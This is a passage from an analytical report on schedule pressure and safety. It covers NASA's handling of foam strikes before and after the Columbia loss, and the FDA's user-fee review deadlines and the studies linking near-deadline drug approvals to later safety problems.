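Requests for images reached managers by three routes. On 22 January, after the military had begun preparing to take the pictures, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They knew of none, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. The team then tried to show a "mandatory" need for images, but could not do so without the images themselves. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who had sent the team's request, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

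The safety staff did not press the engineers' case. They attended the meetings but asked few questions. When a colleague told O'Connor about a possible request for images, he deferred to the Shuttle managers. On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team reported that its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight, but that the uncertainties were large. The mission management team heard a brief oral summary and asked no technical questions, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

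Ham was also concerned about the next Shuttle flight, due in about a month, for which she was to be a launch manager. On 21 January she reread the case for flying after the October strike and told Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". If that case failed, NASA's rules could delay the next launch and therefore Node 2. The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight, not Columbia's crew. She also worried that turning the orbiter for photographs would interrupt its experiments, and believed that NASA could do little about any damage.

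After the accident, the Board asked NASA to examine whether a rescue would have been possible. NASA's engineers found that Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have kept the carbon dioxide in their cabin at a safe level until 15 February. A rescue would have required early confirmation of the damage, a flawless countdown and a second crew willing to risk another foam strike. The Board considered the rescue challenging but feasible.

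### How far the deadline explains the loss

Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Board, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while the workers unanimously reported a lot of it, according to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*. The Board sided with the workers. The monthly charts and e-mails also supported its conclusion, and they date from before the accident, when nobody had a reason to shape them for an investigation. The managers may still have been sincere. They had agreed to the date when they thought it could move, and NASA's culture discouraged their staff from telling them that it had to move.

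The pressure's effect on decisions about foam is harder to show. The best evidence concerns the October strike, which NASA did not log as an anomaly, contrary to its usual practice. If it had, it would have had to deal with the problem before the November launch, and it was running out of time. A delay beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past the agreed 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date. But the Board did not cite any manager who gave the date as the reason. It wrote that the need to keep to the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision.

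Other evidence suggests that managers accepted foam losses out of habit. NASA had been flying with them since 1981, long before Node 2 had a launch date. During Columbia's flight, managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who expected only minor damage. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, and the managers did not ask for a second opinion. Managers were also willing to delay flights for dangers they recognized. In the summer of 2002, when the schedule already had little margin, they grounded the fleet over technical problems that the Board thought they had handled well. Challenger's managers had likewise postponed a launch because of wind on the same day that they dismissed the warning about its seals.

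The deadline probably did the most harm in October 2002, when it discouraged managers from stopping for repairs and gave them a reason to fall back on an old habit. It is a weaker explanation for the refusal to photograph the wing. Taking the pictures would have interrupted some experiments but would not have delayed a launch. They could have caused a delay only if they showed serious damage, which Ham did not expect.

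### Taking the safety rules away from the program

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources. The Rogers Commission had given the same advice 17 years earlier. NASA followed it until a new budget crisis led to a new deadline, which shows that such advice protects safety only while the people who set the schedule are willing to follow it.

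This time NASA let the launch date move, though at first it seemed likely to repeat the mistake. Within weeks of the accident it was working toward another launch as early as July 2003, and then toward one in October. By September O'Keefe had set 11 March 2004 as the earliest possible date and was telling staff that the schedule was flexible, but some members of Congress still thought it too optimistic. Cowing recalled that O'Keefe had earlier asked for launch forecasts to give the chance of acceptable weather instead of the chance of a delay. The Shuttle flew again on 26 July 2005. Node 2 launched in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station still grew beyond core complete.

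The Board's other main remedy was an independent technical authority. The program manager had to deliver flights on time and within budget, but could also waive safety requirements that stood in the way. The Board wanted a separate group of engineers to take charge of those requirements and have sole power to waive them. The group would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Dittemore's board could not have downgraded the October foam strike to an action, because the decision would have belonged to engineers with no stake in Node 2.

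The Board looked to three organizations as models. Naval Reactors, which oversees nuclear propulsion in the US Navy, has a director who serves for eight years, so its leadership does not change with each administration. It encourages dissent and expects managers to examine a proposal more critically themselves if nobody objects to it.

The Navy created its SUBSAFE program after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The program aims to prevent submarines from flooding and to help them surface if they do. A program manager can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted, and other staff check that the work meets the requirements, which the Navy seldom waives. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. In the four decades between then and the Columbia accident, it lost one, the Scorpion, which was not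 SUBSAFE-certified.

The third model, the Aerospace Corporation, is a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from design to launch, do their own analyses and tests, and send the Air Force a letter verifying that the rocket is ready. After the launch, they study how it performed. The Board credited this process with a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

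The comparison was not controlled, so the rockets that received an independent check could also have differed from the others in age and design, and new designs tend to fail more often. The Air Force also had expensive national security payloads to protect, so it had reason to spend more on every stage of the work. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8 percent, without the kind of independent check the Board was recommending, which shows how little can be read into such figures. The SUBSAFE figures have a similar weakness, since the design and operation of submarines also changed after 1963. All three models give good reason to keep safety decisions separate from the schedule, but they do not show how many accidents that would prevent.

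NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who by early 2005 was delegating it to specialists called technical warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who replaced O'Keefe that April, soon moved the authority to the engineering organizations of the field centers, outside the programs' chain of command, with separate lines for safety and medical matters. This gave the job to people who knew the hardware well. But the arrangement was less independent than the body the Board had proposed, because the same organizations also supplied engineers to the programs.

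### The launch of STS-121

On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off another part of the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA suspended flights for almost a year and removed the foam ramp that the piece had come from. The ice-frost ramps, smaller blocks of foam that covered brackets on the outside of the tank, still posed a risk. In its hazard assessment, NASA rated a catastrophic loss from these ramps as probable over the life of the program. A redesign was under way, but it would not be ready for the next mission, STS-121.

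At the readiness review in June 2006, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed the launch and recorded their objections on the flight certificate. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Griffin overruled them. Neither man then tried to block the flight, because they believed the crew could get home even if foam damaged the orbiter. The astronauts could inspect the heat shield in space and, if necessary, shelter on the station until another Shuttle came for them. In a public statement, the two men said that NASA had heard their views and was knowingly accepting the risk.

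Griffin argued in part that a delay in 2006 would lead to more schedule pressure later, because the Bush administration planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010 and NASA had about 16 flights left to finish the station. He accepted that he was putting an orbiter at risk, and said he would move to shut down the program if NASA lost another orbiter.

Sixteen flights between July 2006 and September 2010 would have meant about 3.8 a year. If the redesign had taken, say, six months, the rate would have risen to about 4.3. That would have added some pressure, but far less than NASA had faced before the loss of Columbia. Griffin's argument also treated the retirement date as fixed, but the last Shuttle flew in July 2011. His stronger argument was that a crew could shelter on the station. Columbia's crew did not have that option because their orbiter could not reach the station from its orbit.

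STS-121 launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later. The safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right to launch. Even if the ramps had carried a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the orbiter, the flight would have succeeded 99 times out of 100, and waiting for the redesign might have been better.

The objections got much further in 2006 than the engineers' warnings had in 1986 and 2003. Thiokol's objections never reached the head of the Shuttle program, and Ham cancelled the request for images without speaking to the team that needed them. In 2006 the person making the decision heard the objections directly, and the objectors did not have to prove that the ramps were dangerous, because NASA had already rated them so in its own assessment. Dissenting did not end their careers. Scolese became associate administrator the following year, and O'Connor remained head of safety until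 2011.

They had no veto. In 2002 a RAND-supported task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to a launch, so that no Shuttle could fly without its consent. The Board thought this solution imperfect, but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations for a flight. Griffin made the final decision on STS-121, and he was also responsible for finishing the station before the Shuttle retired.

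## The FDA's review clock, 1992 to 2007

Whereas NASA set its own launch dates, the FDA agreed on its deadlines in 1992 with the companies whose drugs it reviews, in return for money to hire more reviewers.

### Why drug companies began to pay for reviews

Until 1992, the federal budget paid for drug reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) describes a large backlog of applications and growing concern in Congress about patients waiting for new treatments. The AIDS epidemic made the delays harder to defend. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists, many from the group ACT UP, demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency could move quickly for an urgent drug, and in 1987 it had approved AZT, the first HIV treatment, without waiting for the usual last phase of trials. But approving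 a few drugs faster did not give it more reviewers for the rest.

In August 1992 David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, told a House subcommittee that he expected industry fees to help cut the average review from 20 months to 12 for a standard drug and from 12 months to six for a priority one, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 that October. Companies would pay a fee for each application with clinical data, set at $100,000 in 1993 and rising to $233,000 by 1997, plus yearly fees for their factories and products.

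The drug companies did not want their money to replace public funding, so the Act allowed the FDA to collect fees only if Congress kept up the agency's ordinary budget. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and only on costs above the 1992 level. A company owed half the application fee when it applied and the rest after the FDA's decision, whether or not the agency approved the drug. The fees would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them.

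In return, the FDA promised to meet performance goals, which it set out in letters to Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported that the agency and the industry had agreed on these goals without Congress, and that the goals were not legally binding.

### How the clock worked

The review clock started when the FDA received an application. The agency then had 60 days to decide whether the application was complete enough to review, according to *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. If it was incomplete, the FDA could refuse to file it. The agency also classed the drug as priority if it promised a significant improvement over existing drugs, and as standard if it did not.

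The FDA's scientists then examined the company's data, and a second reviewer in each field checked their work. The agency also inspected the factory and could consult an advisory committee of outside experts. Toward the end, it negotiated the wording of the drug's label with the company. A senior official made the decision and sent the company a letter, which stopped the clock.

The FDA tightened its targets in stages. *PDUFA Performance Goals, FY 1993* records its promise to act within 12 months on 55 percent of the applications it received in fiscal year 1994. By 1997 the target was 90 percent, within 12 months for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs. Congress renewed the fees that year, and the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures* shortened the limit for standard drugs to ten months by 2002. The agency could miss the deadline on one application in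 ten and still meet its goal. If a company submitted a major amendment in the last three months of a review, the FDA got three more months.

The FDA could meet the goal by either approving or refusing an application. At the time, it refused applications by sending an "approvable" letter, which listed problems to resolve before approval, or a "non-approvable" letter, which described more serious problems. When the company resubmitted its application, a new two- or six-month clock started.

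If the FDA missed its date for deciding on an application to sell a drug, the drug stayed off the market. The rule for starting human trials is different. As the National Academies' *Natural History of a Drug* explains, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 31 days after the FDA receives its plans unless the agency has objected, so a trial can go ahead even if reviewers run out of time.

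The FDA still had reasons to meet its deadlines. It had to report its performance to Congress every year. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, argued in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that missing a deadline would mainly hurt the agency's reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups would criticize it. The agency also needed Congress to renew the fees every five years. By 2001 the fees paid for almost half of its drug reviews, and without them it would have lost hundreds of reviewers.

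### Faster reviews and heavier workloads

The FDA easily met its first target, acting on 93 percent of the 1994 applications within 12 months. In *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that the review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months to 14, and for a priority drug from 21 months to six. The FDA added reviewers and introduced deadlines at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the deadlines' effect.

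Part of the gain later disappeared for standard drugs with new active ingredients. Their median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001, because more of them needed several rounds of review. The share of approvals of standard drugs and biological products that came in the first round fell from 54 percent to 37 percent over the same period. GAO noted that reviewers who were running late could meet the goal without making a final decision by sending an approvable letter. So when time ran short, the FDA often postponed its decision instead of approving the drug, which made patients wait longer but gave reviewers more time to resolve their doubts.

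The agency's other work suffered. To keep collecting fees, the FDA had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and it also had to cover pay rises that Congress did not fund. Between 1992 and 2000, the staff for everything except drug and biologic reviews fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The agency inspected fewer medical device makers and took longer to review generic drugs.

Reviewers also had more to do. The 1997 goals added deadlines for meeting with companies and answering their questions while a drug was still in development. The FDA's drug center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies in fiscal year 2001. Reviewers estimated that a comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time, mostly in preparation. From 1998 to 2000, an average of 10.5 percent of the FDA's medical officers left each year, about twice the rate at the National Institutes of Health.

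### What reviewers said in 2003

The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed the drug center's reviewers at the request of the center's director. Of those who responded, 58 percent considered six months too short for a priority review, and 25 percent considered ten months too short for a standard one. Among those who had worked at the FDA for at least five years, 40 percent said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth reviews. They mainly blamed a lack of time.

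The Inspector General also found signs that review deadlines were changing how reviewers worked. Reviewers estimated that an advisory committee meeting took about two months to plan and hold, a third of the time allowed for a priority review. The number of these meetings fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, although the FDA was also receiving fewer applications. Label negotiations continued into the final two weeks of review, when companies submitted 27 percent of their label amendments for the 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2001.

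Eighteen percent of respondents said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The published result does not include the source of the pressure, so it is weak evidence that the clock was the cause. Twenty-one percent said their workplace gave little or no room for differing scientific opinions. The Inspector General thought reviewers might keep quiet for fear of slowing a review, and found only one documented disagreement in the files on the 15 new drugs.

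Only 401 of about 846 eligible reviewers took part, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to respond. But suppose that everyone who did not respond thought six months was enough. Then the share of all reviewers who found it too short would still have been about

0.58 × 401 / 846 = 27%.

The complaint in the survey is therefore substantial, even on the assumption least favorable to it. The Inspector General did not investigate whether patients were harmed. In interviews, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the deadlines, and 64 percent of survey respondents were confident in the agency's decisions on safety.

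The Inspector General suggested that the FDA consider adding one or two months to standard reviews and to any review that used an advisory committee. But the agency and the industry had already agreed on the FDA's goals for 2003 to 2007, which kept the limits of ten and six months. The agreement also raised the fees, and the drug center expected to hire nearly 300 more people.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

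Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck developed to cause less stomach bleeding than older arthritis drugs. Merck applied for approval in November 1998, and the FDA gave the drug a priority review because of its possible benefit to the stomach. The agency approved it on 20 May 1999, a few days before the six-month deadline. About 5,000 people had taken Vioxx in trials, which had not shown a clear increase in heart attacks. However, the FDA's medical reviewer wrote that determining whether the drug raised the risk would require data on more patients.

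A larger trial, VIGOR, was already comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. The results came in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and without a placebo group the trial could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, while aspirin, which is known to protect the heart, prevents fewer than half.

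The FDA took the question to its advisory committee in February 2001, but the new label with information about heart risks did not appear until April 2002. The agency could not then order label changes, so it had to negotiate with Merck. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. By then, about 20 million Americans had used it. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it applies the risks seen in trials to the number of people taking the drug.

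A longer review deadline would probably not have kept Vioxx off the market. If the FDA had treated it as a standard drug, the 12-month limit then in force would have run out in November 1999, four months before the VIGOR results. To keep the drug off the market, the agency would have had to refuse approval until Merck answered the question about its effect on the heart, and the actual deadline allowed the agency to do that. The short review may have made officials less willing to insist on an answer, but the approval date alone does not show that it did.

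The longest delay came after the VIGOR results, when the application deadline no longer mattered. The terms of the user fees are easier to fault for this period. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. That year's renewal lifted the ban only for drugs whose applications arrived from October 2002 onward, which excluded Vioxx. The office that tracked side effects advised the office that had approved the drugs, and the approving office decided what to do about them. In the Inspector General's survey, 66 percent of respondents were only somewhat or not at all confident that the FDA adequately monitored drugs after approval.

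### Lives saved and the pull toward speed

In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the fee program was to blame for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. They calculated the benefit by estimating the economic gain to patients and drug companies and converting it into years of life, so it includes company profits and is not a count of patients whose lives were saved. Their work supports the view that faster access was valuable, but the number of lives saved remains unclear.

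A longer review could not have caught every dangerous drug either. Bromfenac, another painkiller, took almost 28 months to approve, and its maker withdrew it in 1998 after 11 months on sale. It caused serious liver damage in about one user in 20,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such case before approval, the company would have needed to test it on about 60,000 people, since

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 ≈ 95%.

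More time to review the data from a few thousand patients would not have revealed a danger this rare, although it could have helped with warning signs already in the data. Carpenter and his colleagues later found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before their deadlines.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the fees had made drug approval favor the industry's financial interests, and that only a fully government-funded agency could be independent. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) raises a similar concern, noting that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. Since a company paid the same fee whether its drug was approved or refused, the fees did not directly reward the FDA for approving drugs. The industry had more influence over how the agency used its time and staff. For ten years, the fees funded faster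 decisions on new drugs but no monitoring of those drugs after approval.

Full public funding would have removed the industry's leverage over the budget, but Congress could still have imposed the same deadlines. Lawmakers would also have had to provide enough money for the reviewers, which they had failed to do before 1992.

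## Whether drug deadlines led to unsafe approvals

If deadlines pushed the FDA into approving unsafe drugs, drugs approved just before a deadline should have had more safety problems than others. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that these drugs did. FDA economists disputed the data. Researchers have since tested the claim on more drugs, over longer periods and, in one case, with a different kind of deadline.

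### The two months before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied new drugs approved under the FDA's user-fee program, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They chose this window because the FDA's goals gave the agency a reason to finish a 12-month review in the eleventh or twelfth month. By the thirteenth month the application already counted as late, so a few more weeks would not hurt the agency's record.

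Drugs approved near the deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons (odds ratio 5.5). They were also more likely to receive a new black-box warning, the most serious on a drug's label, after they went on sale (odds ratio 4.4).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If companies withdrew 2 percent of ordinary drugs, for example, the odds of withdrawal would be 2 to 98. Multiplying those odds by 5.5 would give a withdrawal rate of about 10 percent for the near-deadline drugs.

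The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal result ran from 1.3 to 27.8. In the same example, the lower end would mean that companies withdrew 2.6 percent of near-deadline drugs, hardly more than usual, and the upper end would mean 36 percent. The interval is wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so one or two more or fewer can change the result substantially. It does not include 1, the value for no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but these data do not show whether the added risk was slight or very large.

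### The dispute over the 2008 data

The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues pointed out mistakes in the study, and Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings", but said that "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records. He put his raw data online with a 151-page memo and maintained that his conclusions held.

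The revised figures count drugs with either a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal. The odds ratios here are calculated from the published percentages and are not adjusted for differences between the drugs.

| Version | Problems among near-deadline drugs | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | 3.4 |

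Three percent of 226 drugs is about seven, and 5 percent is about 11. If the groups stayed roughly the same size, about four more problem drugs in the comparison group were enough to cut the odds ratio by more than a third. The revised percentages work out to about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times, which gives a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.5 to 7.9. The link was weaker after the correction but still present, and it depended on about two dozen problem drugs.

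### Larger studies and the FDA's reply

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first checked whether deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they calculated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month of review. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped by a factor of 12. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

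Standard drugs provided a further test because their deadline changed. Under the 12-month limit, approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After 1997, as the limit fell to ten months, a peak appeared in the tenth month, though the drop after it was less sharp. Differences in the drugs themselves can't easily explain this shift, so the deadlines almost certainly caused the bunching.

The team then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of drugs already available for that disease, the company's record of approvals and the year of the application. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. The standard error for withdrawals implies an interval of about 1.5 to 32, which is no more precise than the one from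 2008. These drugs also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. Companies discontinued some of their dosage forms more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the label. Even if the FDA was right to approve a drug, a hurried label could leave out a warning or give too little guidance on who should avoid it. To look for signs of this, they checked whether drugs approved from 1986 to 2006 had gone before an advisory committee. Drugs with a deadline were significantly less likely to have had a committee review than drugs without one. Among all the drugs, those approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to have had one, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models. The findings support the idea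 that deadlines crowded out advice, but they do not show that the missing meetings would have revealed the later problems.

FDA economists rejected the new results too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained "several clear errors" and that the analysis left out other differences between the drugs that could explain the link. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The economists had an interest in defending their agency, and Carpenter had one in defending his earlier work, so the dispute has to be judged on the data, not on motives.

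Three members of the same FDA group later worked with others on a study that used internal records. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 new drugs that companies had submitted for approval from November 1997 onward and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, companies had withdrawn 11 of the drugs for safety reasons, and 30 of the drugs had received new black-box warnings. The timing of approval within the review period made no significant difference to either outcome. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not have been able to foresee these problems from the data they had.

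However, so few drugs had problems that the study could easily have missed a real effect. If a quarter of the 219 drugs were approved near their deadlines, then by a rough calculation, those drugs' odds of a new black-box warning would have had to be about 2.4 times as high as the other drugs' for the difference to be statistically significant. Their odds of withdrawal would have had to be about four times as high.

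Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a smaller difference that same year. They followed 222 new drugs and biological products, approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to a summary in BMJ, the FDA approved 52 of them within 60 days of their deadlines. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the study's results. The FDA and the companies took 123 safety actions (three withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings and 59 safety communications), which affected 71 of the products. Products approved near their deadlines had 1.9 times as many actions as the others, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05.

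This is the most persuasive of the near-deadline studies because it has many more safety actions to work with, and nobody who wrote it had taken part in the dispute over the 2008 data. But it also counts milder events, which makes an effect easier to find. A safety communication may concern a manageable side effect, and even a black-box warning does not mean that the FDA should have refused the drug. The FDA's study, Downing's and the 2012 study also cover many of the same drugs, so they are only partly independent. Together, they make a modest increase in later safety problems more likely than not, though the four- or fivefold increases reported in 2008 are probably too high.

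### Whether faster reviews are less safe

Deadlines could also do harm by speeding up reviews in general, and a comparison within the user-fee period would miss some of that harm. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues looked for this broader effect by comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, 21.2 percent of the earlier drugs received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 26.7 percent of the later ones, an increase of about a quarter.

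Better detection could account for much of the increase. Doctors and regulators became better at finding side effects over those years, so a drug approved in 1998 might have received a warning when an equally dangerous drug from 1980 did not. The FDA may also have become quicker to issue warnings after Vioxx. A comparison of two periods cannot separate these changes from the effect of faster reviews. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, an earlier paper by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings before and after the law. However, some of them worked at the FDA, and many of the later drugs had not been on sale long when they wrote it in 2006. They did find that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to receive a warning, which suggests that some warnings partly reflect how many people take a drug, since rare side effects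 show up sooner in a popular one.

Better detection is a much weaker explanation for the near-deadline results, because it would have affected all drugs on sale, whether or not the FDA had approved them just before a deadline. The 2012 study also adjusted for the year the company applied.

Other researchers have compared the length of individual reviews, with conflicting results. The economist Mary Olson found in 2008 that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects. Other economists found no such link after adjusting for a drug's novelty and for the lag between its launch abroad and its arrival in the United States. More novel drugs and those with a shorter lag had more serious side effects. But adjusting for the lag may hide some of any harm done by faster reviews, because a faster review shortens the lag and so gives doctors abroad less time to notice a drug's dangers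 before it reaches American patients.

Drugs given priority review have had more safety problems after approval, but this may be partly because of which drugs the FDA chooses to hurry. In the 2017 study by FDA staff, priority drugs had 3.5 times the odds of a later black-box warning. But these drugs were often for serious diseases, so they differed from standard drugs in more than review time. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a later study of drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018, also found more safety problems among priority drugs in a simple comparison. After adjusting for other features, it found only two independent predictors of these problems: whether patients took the drug long-term and whether it had a black-box warning at approval.

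Downing found that products the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had about half as many later safety actions as the rest. This may be because the agency can approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear. If so, a short review is sometimes a sign of a safe drug, and average review length is a poor measure of the harm deadlines do.

### Rushed judgement or hard cases

The same possibility raises a problem for the near-deadline studies. If reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and spend longer on those with worrying results, the hard cases would tend to reach the deadline. Those drugs would also have more safety problems later, even if the reviewers had judged each one carefully. Adjusting for a drug's disease, novelty and priority status removes only part of this bias, since two drugs for the same disease can have very different trial results.

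Carpenter and colleagues found signs that drugs approved near the deadline had fewer advisory committee reviews than other drugs. The FDA tends to consult its committees on difficult applications, so if these had been more common near the deadline, drugs approved then should have had more reviews. This is a small reason to doubt that difficult applications fully explain the safety problems of near-deadline drugs.

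A better test needs a deadline that has nothing to do with how long a drug has been under review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, used the ends of months and of the calendar year. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. No rule required these increases. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, so a formal quota would have produced a rush then. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break.

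They then compared drugs for the same disease that regulators had approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of side effects than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union, although the American result fell just short of statistical significance. Because the drugs were approved in the same year, better detection in later years could not explain the difference. The difference was also larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

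American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and drugs approved that week had about 2.4 times as many reports of side effects as other drugs. Neither increase appeared in Europe, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. Before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe.

These results could also arise if regulators left hard cases until the end of the year, but Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December had unusual chemistry, worked in a newer way or had spent longer under review. They also tested whether companies timed weak applications so that the decision would fall in December. They calculated when each American drug would have received its decision if the FDA had used exactly the time allowed. Drugs approved in December had more reports of side effects than others, but drugs due for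 a decision in December did not.

Of these studies, this one is best able to separate rushed judgement from hard cases, but it has weaknesses. A drug can be chemically ordinary and still have confusing trial results that an official would rather leave for later. The researchers counted a drug once for every disease it treats, and they grouped the results by disease instead of by drug when calculating uncertainty. A few widely used drugs approved in Thanksgiving week could therefore make that week's result look more certain than it is. As a check, the researchers also looked at the week before Lunar New Year, when the FDA had no reason to hurry. In their American data, drugs approved that week had about 67 percent more reports of deaths than other drugs. Chance or something other than haste must have produced that difference, and it could have contributed to the others.

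Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible reason why hurried regulators would approve drugs they could have refused. The public sees how many drugs an agency approves each year, and a refusal brings an immediate protest from the company and sometimes from patients. Harm from a bad approval usually appears years later, and nobody sees the harm that a refusal prevented. The FDA also approves about 60 percent of the applications it receives, so approval may become the default when officials are short of time.

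Rushed judgement probably causes some unsafe approvals or inadequate labels. The calendar study supports this for year-end rushes, and the near-deadline studies show a similar pattern under the user-fee deadlines. But none of these studies measures how much of the near-deadline increase comes from haste rather than hard cases.

### Lives lost and lives saved

Cohen and colleagues estimated the number of deaths due to rushed December reviews in the United States and the European Union. An average of 77 drugs won approval there each December, and a drug approved at another time of year had about 1,200 reports of side effects. If December drugs have 20 percent more reports, and 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, the cost is

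77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year.

Under other assumptions, their estimate was up to 9,000. For each figure, the economists assumed that haste explained the whole December difference and that the drug caused every reported death, although a report records only a suspicion. On the other hand, many side effects are never reported. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from the drugs. The economists acknowledged that if regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm.

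Philipson's estimates include benefits, but for the user-fee program as a whole. Even with the highest estimate of harm and the lowest estimate of benefit, the program had a net gain equivalent to 84,000 years of life. That figure leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Part of the gain also came from the extra reviewers, not the deadlines. The program could therefore have saved lives overall while the rush before each deadline caused some deaths.

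These totals are of limited use in deciding whether to give reviewers more time at the end. Cohen and colleagues suggested a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a year-end rush would get a second check in early January before going on sale. Regulators could do the same with drugs approved just before a review deadline. Suppose this delayed each drug by a month, and let *B* be the number of lives an average drug saves in a year. The delay would cost *B*/12 lives per drug. Suppose too that haste explained the whole gap in Carpenter's revised figures, between 15 and 5 percent, and that the second check would remove it. If each problem it prevented would have killed *H* people, the check would save 0.10*H* lives per drug. It would be worthwhile when

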